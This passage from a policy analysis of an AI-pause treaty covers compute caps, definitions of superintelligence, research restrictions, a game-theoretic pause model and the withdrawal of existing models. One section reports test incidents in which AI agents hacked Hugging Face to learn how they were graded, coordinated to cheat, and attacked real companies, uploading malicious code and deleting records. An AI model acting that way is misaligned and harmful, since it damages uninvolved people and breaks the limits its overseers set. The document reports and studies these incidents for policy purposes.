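
Naming a model instead of a number does not solve this. A 2023 open letter, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes in its data-centre bill, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The demand was easy to understand, but the letter gave no way of measuring power.

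Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. *Keep the Future Human* usefully proposes adding the large model's training FLOP to the small model's total. This rule seems workable with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but with a limit of 10^24 it would rule out almost any model that learned from GPT-4 or its successors, including many small ones that run on a laptop. A drafter who chose the lower limit would have to decide whether to ban those models too or to count only large models trained after the agreement took effect.

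### Limits based on what a model can do

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a direct limit on capability, which Scher and colleagues say they would prefer, can only be checked after training. That may be acceptable if a model slightly over the limit does little harm and its developer can delete it, but not if the first such model escapes or is stolen.

Several companies have already promised to stop at such a limit. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office cites pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards. It says that none of them has done anything meaningful to honor the pledges, even though all three have reported cases of their AI breaking into other companies' systems. The problem with letting developers decide when they have reached their own limit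 is that they might answer that those incidents fell short of it.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would take that decision away from them. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wrote it for the British Parliament. The bill lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would be a crime. So would reckless work, and the bill presumes a substantial risk wherever a skill has materially improved. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that might carry over to the four skills.

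Few, if any, general models seem able to pass. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws, and one that explains things more clearly may also be more persuasive. Read strictly, the bill would therefore stop most progress in general AI, even though it contains no FLOP figure and mentions compute only as something for the government to monitor. A looser reading would require experts to agree on what is "material" in a trial where the defendant could face life imprisonment.

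Capability tests are more useful for tightening an existing limit. The MIRI draft agreement lets the inspectorate test models from the approved range and lower the limits if the models are too capable.

### Banning superintelligence by definition

The simplest demand is to ban superintelligence without specifying how it might be built. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues for such a ban without giving any compute figure. He points out that the 2025 call for a prohibition drew support from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. It would have been much harder to unite them behind a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Unlike a compute limit, a definition of superintelligence also doesn't go out of date when methods improve.

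The proposed definitions differ a lot, however. ControlAI's bill covers AI that can seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape oversight and "upend international stability". Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers AI that can disempower humanity. It also covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

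That last definition may already apply. On the day Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill in September 2026, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the bill would ban a product that was already on sale. The British definition could apply too late, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, and a prosecutor might have to wait until one had done so.

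Both bills therefore add a more practical restriction. Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator is running, though their summary doesn't define "advanced". ControlAI's bill would make it a crime to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each important stage. This target is unusual but perhaps good, since many people who fear superintelligence expect it to come from AI that improves AI. But an inspector would have to read a company's internal records to find out who approved each stage.

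Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British one in September 2026 as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely succeed (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The government won't support it but is looking at narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The definition seems to belong in the treaty's opening article, where the public can use it to understand what the agreement is for. The MIRI draft agreement has this structure, with a definition that expresses the purpose and a number that inspectors can use.

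### Starting in stages

Governments might not accept any of these limits immediately. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and track chips domestically. Next they would exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP and test ways to verify it.

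Green and colleagues support a similar approach for fossil fuels, in which countries start with promises that others can check easily and add harder ones as trust grows. But their first step already stops new projects, whereas the first two stages for AI would not stop any training. Developers who saw a ban coming would also have a strong incentive to finish their largest runs beforehand, much as oil producers might pump faster before a limit. The treaty draft that accompanied the book also advises against smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control.

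Making the ban's start conditional may be better than phasing it in slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about slowing down. Negotiators could take these statements at face value and have the full ban take effect as soon as both the United States and China have ratified it. Until then, signatories could promise not to start any training run larger than the largest already completed.

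### Exemptions that could swallow the rule

The MIRI draft agreement lets the inspectorate exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities" that its director-general considers safe. Exempt runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The United States and China can each veto an exemption, but the draft does not limit which kinds of activity can qualify. The earlier draft required a two-thirds vote of its larger council.

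Politicians will find a medical exemption the hardest to refuse. Some medical AI is clearly specialised, such as a system that looks for tumours in X-rays. But a system that reads patients' notes, discusses symptoms and suggests treatments needs much of the knowledge and reasoning of a general model. A company could train a general model on data that includes plenty of medical textbooks and sell it to hospitals, and the model's medical purpose would then be a poor guide to its capabilities.

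Safety research raises a harder problem, because researchers who want to know whether a more capable model would deceive its developers may have to train one. Every major developer also does safety research and could describe its next frontier model as a test subject. MIRI's list includes safety evaluations, which mostly need existing models, but not training new models for research. Leaving it out seems right for a strict ban, but it makes some useful research impossible.

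The danger with narrow systems is that the label can be misleading. A model that only writes software sounds specialised, but it may be more useful for building the next AI than a model that writes poetry and gives legal advice. Self-driving systems are easier to classify because they can do little besides steer a vehicle.

Governments may want to exempt themselves, and this could be the largest loophole. The MIRI draft agreement sets the same limits for military and intelligence data centres as for others, but allows less intrusive monitoring of them. ControlAI's bill applies to the British state as well as to companies. It also would not let a developer argue in its defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary code or was a by-product of other research.

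The safest exemption would be based on what a model cannot do. A developer could get permission for a large training run if the training data and the form of the output made general ability very unlikely, as with protein structures or weather maps. The permission would lapse if tests showed that the model had general ability.

### A possible text

A negotiator who favoured the low limit could combine these drafts roughly as follows. The wording is illustrative, and the numbers are MIRI's.

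1. No party shall carry out or permit training that brings the total for any model above 10^24 FLOP. This applies to runs already under way.
2. The total for a model includes all training of its weights. It also includes the training of any larger model whose output the developer used, if that larger model dates from after this agreement took effect.
3. A model that existed when this agreement took effect may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training in total.
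4. The inspectorate may license a larger run only if the resulting model will lack general abilities. Each licence covers one run, and the intended use of a model is not a ground for granting one.
5. These rules bind governments and armed forces as well as companies.
6. This agreement takes effect when the United States and China have both ratified it. Until then, no signatory shall start or permit a run larger than the largest one completed before signature.

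Developers would probably fight hardest over the third paragraph, because a fixed total would give each model they already sell an allowance that eventually runs out.

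## Keeping the ban effective as methods improve

An oil field closed by a government stays closed however good drilling methods become. A training cap is less secure because it limits the compute used to train a model, not what the model can do. As methods improve, training runs at the cap will produce more capable models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a compute limit would not pause AI development, because methods and training data would keep improving.

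The erosion is easy to calculate if it is steady. Suppose developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given capability, and call the cap C. After t years, a run at the cap is worth

effective compute = C × g^t

in terms of today's methods. The cap is worth M times as much as today when g^t = M, so t = ln M / ln g.

MIRI's cap is 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, used about 4 × 10^24. If g is 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use, developers could legally train an equally capable model after ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.3 years. If g is 1.3, they would have to wait 5.3 years.

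### How fast methods improve

Nobody has measured g well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The full paper of the same name (2025) also compared models trained with similar amounts of compute in different years, which is close to what would happen under a cap. Their capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale.

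Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got a growth rate of 0.92 log points a year. That makes g equal to e^0.92, or about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The four estimates disagree partly because they measure different things:

- The price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of better chips, suggests a g of 3.2. This estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025).
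- The compute needed to train language models halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes g about 2.7.
- The compute needed to train image classifiers halved about every nine months, which makes g about 2.5.
- Counting only the improvements that help training runs of every size gives a g of just 1.09.

A LessWrong forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher estimate, a 60-fold yearly gain, though a commenter gave several reasons to think this too high.

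| Yearly gain g | Source | Until the cap is worth 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Until it is worth 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Gains that help runs of every size | 16 years | 53 years |
| 1.3 | Illustration of slow progress | 5.3 years | 18 years |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 1.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI | 9 months | 2.6 years |

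Even an eroding cap would slow AI down a lot. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If g is 2.5, effective compute has therefore been growing more than 12-fold a year, and under a fixed cap it would grow only 2.5-fold. A low cap also starts well behind the frontier, so at that rate nobody could lawfully match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP for five years. A cap set at the size of today's largest runs has no such margin, because the first improvement in methods would let developers surpass today's best models.

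### Whether the gains depend on large runs

The low figure of 1.09 matters because a treaty would confine developers to smaller runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested how much past improvements help at different run sizes. An earlier estimate put the total gain over about a decade at 22,000-fold. But for runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that faster chips would bring over ten years.

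Most of the difference came from switching to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and from better balancing the size of a model with the amount of training data. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of such changes grows with the size of the training run, so some of the apparent steady improvement in methods came from developers using more compute.

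This is encouraging for a cap, but drafters shouldn't rely on it. A run of 10^24 FLOP is 100 million times larger than one of 10^16, so it can benefit from many improvements that do nothing for tiny models. The finding also suggests that progress comes in jumps. If two changes explain most of a decade's gain, methods could improve little for several years under a treaty, and then a discovery could suddenly make the cap much too high.

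Making a discovery may also take much less compute than exploiting it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than 8 H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft agreement doesn't require anyone to declare fewer than 16 H100s or report a run below 10^22 FLOP, so a small team could do the same work lawfully and unobserved unless the treaty also restricted research. Larger experiments would be easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small models fail in big ones.

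### When existing models do the research

The first pillar would leave existing AI models running, and unlike coal mines, these models can look for better ways to do the work that produced them. They are already doing some of this research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own research and development its models perform. Tadepalli describes how the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had taken it over. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

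Outsiders can't check this figure, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and the company published only totals. But even a share half as large would undermine an assumption in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training, which is much easier to check than what a running model is working on.

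Running these models is also getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a model from January 2025 that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

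A drafter shouldn't use 13 as the value of g, because it measures the fall in the price of running a model, not in the compute needed to train one. Part of that fall comes from better chips and competition between sellers. The result also depends heavily on the method. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices over 2025 and 2026 fell by about 10% a year when tracking the same models, and by about half when adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text before they answer. Still, the chips that a treaty leaves in place will probably do more research each year, and companies could use them to look for ways around the cap.

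Tadepalli asks whether AI research could speed itself up in this way without any more chips or human researchers. For this to happen in the model, AI must take over research tasks fast enough and become efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does. The second condition requires efficiency to at least double with each doubling of total research effort. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, just enough for progress to accelerate. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration.

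The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A treaty would restrict that compute, so the acceleration would probably be weaker than in the model. Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI should target efficiency gains. At the central estimate, they would need to reduce the return on research by about 6% to rule out an acceleration, but they would need to reduce it by 57% if efficiency is growing at the top of the estimated range.

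### Lowering the cap every year

The simplest remedy is to divide the cap by g each year. If g is 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Developers could then train new models, but none much more capable than the first ones trained under the treaty.

The schedule depends on a number that nobody knows, and the parties would have reasons to argue about it. For example, a government whose companies are good at small models would want a slow schedule. MIRI's draft leaves the decision to officials. The director-general of the inspectorate can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The United States and China can each veto the change, so either could keep the cap high by withholding approval.

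An automatic reduction would be safer. A clause could read: "Every January, the inspectorate shall divide all limits on training by the gain in efficiency that it measured in the previous year. If the parties dispute the measurement, it shall divide the limits by three." The inspectorate could measure the gain by training test models with the best methods it knows of, but it would miss any method that a developer kept secret.

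The reviews would also have to happen more often than the five-yearly reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because if g is 3, a fixed cap would become 243 times as permissive in five years.

A falling cap eventually becomes hard to enforce. To keep unmonitored chips equally harmless, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall by the same factor. With g at 3, it would be fewer than two chips after two years and about one after two and a half. Before long, inspectors would have to monitor powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the cap can therefore keep a treaty going for some years, but not for decades if methods keep improving at anything like the current rate.

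### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow g itself. The MIRI draft agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or let developers train it with much less compute;
- methods for training a model across many small sites, or for getting around the FLOP limits in other ways;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
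- better designs for AI chips, which would use less electricity and so make a secret data centre easier to hide.

The inspectorate would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

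Unlike a schedule, this might prevent a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. They also worry that AI that works quite differently from today's might need far fewer chips, which would make a limit on compute nearly useless.

The boundary of the ban is the hardest part to draft. A statistician who finds a faster way to fit climate models may also have found a faster way to train language models, and might not know it. The draft agreement would have each country set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. That makes sense, but a scientist would have to hand over a result that could make their career and tell nobody else about it.

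A fossil fuel treaty has no comparable drawback, since governments can refuse drilling licences without restricting geological research. Scher and colleagues accept that limits on research are normally a bad idea but defend these ones as necessary. They point to American precedents such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

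Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent. The United States treated it as a military item until 1996 and used that status to hinder private companies from developing and spreading it. Cryptography now protects ordinary people's bank accounts. AI research resembles cryptography more than bomb design, because most of its uses are civilian and many people already know how to do it.

Restricting research also puts researchers at risk. The draft suggests interviewing people who used to work on restricted topics and tracking where they work, although they would have broken no law. A government with weak courts could use the same powers against scientists it dislikes. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely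 to arrive soon. Someone who doubts that it is has little reason to accept these powers and would do better to support a falling cap, even though it would not last as long.

### Inspecting research and inspecting oil fields

Newell and Simms rely on fossil fuel sites being easy to monitor, both for governments and for campaigners with satellite images. They also expect each round of checking to build trust, so that countries become willing to promise more.

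Large AI data centres are also visible from space, but inspectors need to know what the chips inside are doing. Research is even harder to monitor, because chips are its only large physical trace and it may need few of them. Campaigners could do little of this checking, since most of it requires access to company secrets or police powers. A treaty with research limits would therefore lack much of the outside scrutiny that makes the fossil fuel proposal attractive.

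Scher lists 28 ways to check or support research limits, and says that some are not ready and some may prove undesirable. Most rely on people. Governments could reward whistleblowers, interview researchers, place auditors inside AI companies and review papers before publication. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties they collect, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also test whether new models had improved more than their declared methods could explain.

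These methods have a fair chance of working because few people can advance the frontier. Scher puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level. But that guess is about human researchers, who fear prison and sometimes tell others about secret work. The threat of prison doesn't deter AI models that do research, and anyone with the weights can copy them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If that remains true, models that can do useful AI research will soon run on machines that inspectors won't see. This is a strong reason to start before such models are widely available.

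Newell and Simms borrow the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one, which makes the precedent weaker than it looks. If an AI treaty depended on such demands, governments might be too cautious to make them.

### How long a pause can last while compute grows

Inspection is useful only if a country that discovers a breach still has time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how that time changes during a pause. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year.

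The lagging country advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If it secretly restarts when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. If it restarts a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has many more chips by then and is no further behind.

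Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to comply. In the main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both are back to 1. Let p be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 0.32. If the catching-up time is w months and inspectors would find a breach at an average rate of m per month, then p = 1 − e^(−mw). The countries therefore need m to be at least 0.383 / w, so a shorter w requires more monitoring.

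Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, and w must be at least 6.9 months. The catching-up time falls below that after 18.9 months. From then on, the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost them more than the pause is worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would comply |
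|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

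Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The table shows how much the answer depends on those choices. The assumed growth in compute, fourfold each year, may also be too fast. Epoch AI reported in a November 2026 item in *Our latest work* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Slower growth would give the countries more time.

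The game also leaves out much of what treaties normally do. It covers a single round of decisions, so a country can't lose the benefits of future cooperation by cheating, and the only punishment is a return to the race. Sanctions would make cheating less tempting. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a disaster in itself. But in one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start and overtakes the paused leader, and the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first.

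The model shows that two countries can keep their promises perfectly and still have less time to respond each year. This result depends only on the follower's research capacity continuing to grow during the pause, not on the invented payoffs. It is a serious problem for long pauses, such as the five-year pause between the United States and China in one proposal Gan discusses, which is more than three times the 18.9 months in the example. Improving methods would probably make this problem worse, because if they continued to advance under a fixed cap, a secret project would need less compute each year while also having more of it.

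A treaty could require faster detection over time. Finding a breach after 10 months would be soon enough at the start of Gan's pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too late a year later. The treaty could also limit the number of chips. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, so the first pillar would probably last longer if the parties also agreed not to add more chips.

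## Drafting the second pillar: winding down AI that already exists

Even if governments stopped licensing new fields and mines, the existing ones would still hold too much carbon. In *Existing Fossil Fuel Extraction Would Warm the World beyond 1.5 °C*, Trout, Muttitt and colleagues (2022) added up what companies could extract from about 25,000 oil and gas fields and from coal mines in the nine largest coal-producing countries, including projects under construction. Burning all of it would release about 936 billion tonnes of CO2, almost half of it from coal. For an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, the world could emit only about 580 billion tonnes from 2018 onwards. Nearly 40% of these developed reserves (1 − 580/936) would therefore have to stay in the ground.

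Trout and colleagues call the 936 billion tonnes "committed emissions" because lock-in makes them likely unless somebody closes the sites. The 40% figure assumes no large-scale carbon capture or removal, as Holst (2022) noted in *Existing oil, gas, and coal extraction sites need to be closed down*, an announcement from the journal's publisher. The share grows with delay because each year's emissions use up part of the budget. Oil Change International, a campaign group that worked on the study, put the share at 60% in 2023.

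The fossil fuel treaty needs a second pillar because of these numbers. Whether an AI treaty needs one depends on how much harm existing AI will do if nobody trains new models.

### Whether existing AI has committed harm

The AI equivalent of committed emissions would be the harm that today's models cause if their owners run them until the chips wear out. Trout and colleagues could add up tonnes of CO2 because each tonne does about the same damage wherever it comes from. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because a model might answer a billion questions harmlessly and then help somebody shut down a hospital. People can also adapt. Once a company has fixed a software flaw, no model can use that flaw against it again.

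There is more evidence about this harm than a year ago, because AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reached the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

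Anthropic then searched its own records and described three break-ins by its Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In all four cases, Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

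Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing the task recklessly. When its researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

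These results don't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The testers asked the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that come with the public versions. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe as the four. In those four, each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. The safeguards on one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three cases the company studied closely.

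The OpenAI case is harder to dismiss because many agents took part. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, describes agents that coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and put pressure on one another. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that the safety community has mostly treated these events as a crisis for alignment, which means getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend.

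Misuse by people is a separate danger, and Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave this model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good. Epoch AI later judged that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, so it thought it could manage the danger. But those safeguards have to keep working for as long as the model is in service. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed, in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

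Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the blog post discusses, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. In October, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed this judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had only Anthropic's own report to work from, and no better method was available. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

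If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, existing models do not commit the world to catastrophe the way existing oil fields commit it to warming, and a ban on training more capable models would prevent most of the risk. This is the main reason to make the second pillar milder in an AI treaty than in the fossil fuel treaty.

But an existing model can still become more capable if its owner gives it better tools, runs more copies or does whatever post-training the treaty allows. It might also help build its successor. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So a treaty should at least include ways to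 withdraw a model that turns out worse than expected, and to limit the chips that could run it or train the next one.

### Five options for existing models and chips

| Option | What owners would have to do | What it would achieve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave present models in use | Nothing | Keeps the benefits people already have | Misuse, accidents and the means to train a successor |
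| Move chips into monitored sites | Declare and sometimes relocate chips | Makes secret training harder | All permitted use of existing models |
| Let the chip stock shrink | Retire chips without replacing them | Slows any later attempt to train | Models that run on the remaining chips |
| Withdraw particular models | Stop running the models named | Removes the worst known models | Similar models, and undeclared copies |
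| Retire all frontier models | Stop running every model above a set level | Ends most large-scale use | Open-weight models and stolen copies |

The MIRI draft agreement combines the first two options. Each country would have to declare its larger groups of chips, update the declaration at least every 90 days, and get approval, with two weeks' notice, to move any of them. Inspectors could require slow network connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than inference does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

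Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips in place is a compromise. A country that left the agreement could start training soon afterwards. If everyone had dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter warning time because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter most cheating.

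MIRI's draft would also let the United States and China cap yearly chip production, but the cap is supposed to allow for replacements and modest growth, so nothing that exists would have to shrink. In the fossil fuel treaty's terms, the draft therefore has a strong first pillar and almost no second one.

Withdrawing particular models fits the 2026 evidence better than treating all models alike, since Mythos 5 behaved much worse in Anthropic's tests than the models that followed it. Withdrawal also exposes a conflict between the pillars. A government that closes an old coal plant can replace it with something cleaner, but a ban on new training would stop developers from replacing a bad model with a better one. If a training ban had begun when Mythos 5 was the newest model, Mythos 5 might have stayed in service for years. Developers could still try to repair such a model with post-training,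 so a withdrawal clause should give them a short time to try before the model is withdrawn.

Retiring every frontier model would be the closest equivalent to closing every mine. It would make sense if one of the models already in use could cause a catastrophe and nobody could tell which. On present evidence, the drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits. Programmers, doctors and translators would lose tools they rely on. Security teams would lose the models they use to find flaws before attackers do, while criminals with stolen or open-weight copies would keep theirs. Announcing a retirement date would also give people a reason to steal weights or distil models before then.

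Full retirement seems more useful as an emergency measure. For example, a treaty could let its members suspend all frontier models for 30 days after a serious incident and require a new vote for each extension. Hospitals and other essential services would need plans in place for operating without the models.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

Taking a hosted model out of service is technically simple because the model runs on chips the developer owns or rents. Developers routinely do this when they replace old versions, though customers sometimes object. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but after complaints it restored the model for paying customers within days.

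The European Union has the most direct legal power to require a withdrawal. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model through the developer's systems or by examining its source code. It can also start a formal dialogue with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

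These powers apply only to the European market, however. A company could comply by blocking customers in Europe while still serving the rest of the world and using the model in its own research. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month and kept offering it elsewhere. A treaty would have to require every member to pass a similar law that also covers internal use.

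American regulators have ordered companies to delete models that were built by misusing data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models that it had developed using customers' photos without proper consent. That case would not help a regulator who thought a lawfully trained model was dangerous. Congress would probably have to create the power to order such a model deleted.

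For chips, Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, under which the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. This would be expensive, but the procedure is familiar, and a court can look up a chip's market price. A frontier model would be harder to price because its value depends on sales the developer has not made yet.

A withdrawal order should also deal with the weights. A developer that keeps them can restart the model in minutes, but deleting them would prevent researchers from studying what went wrong. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so some developers would resist deletion. A drafter could require the developer to delete all copies except one, which inspectors would keep sealed on a drive with no network connection. The sealed copy would be worth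 stealing, so for the most dangerous models complete deletion is probably safer.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model, and anyone who has can make more copies. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people could still find the model.

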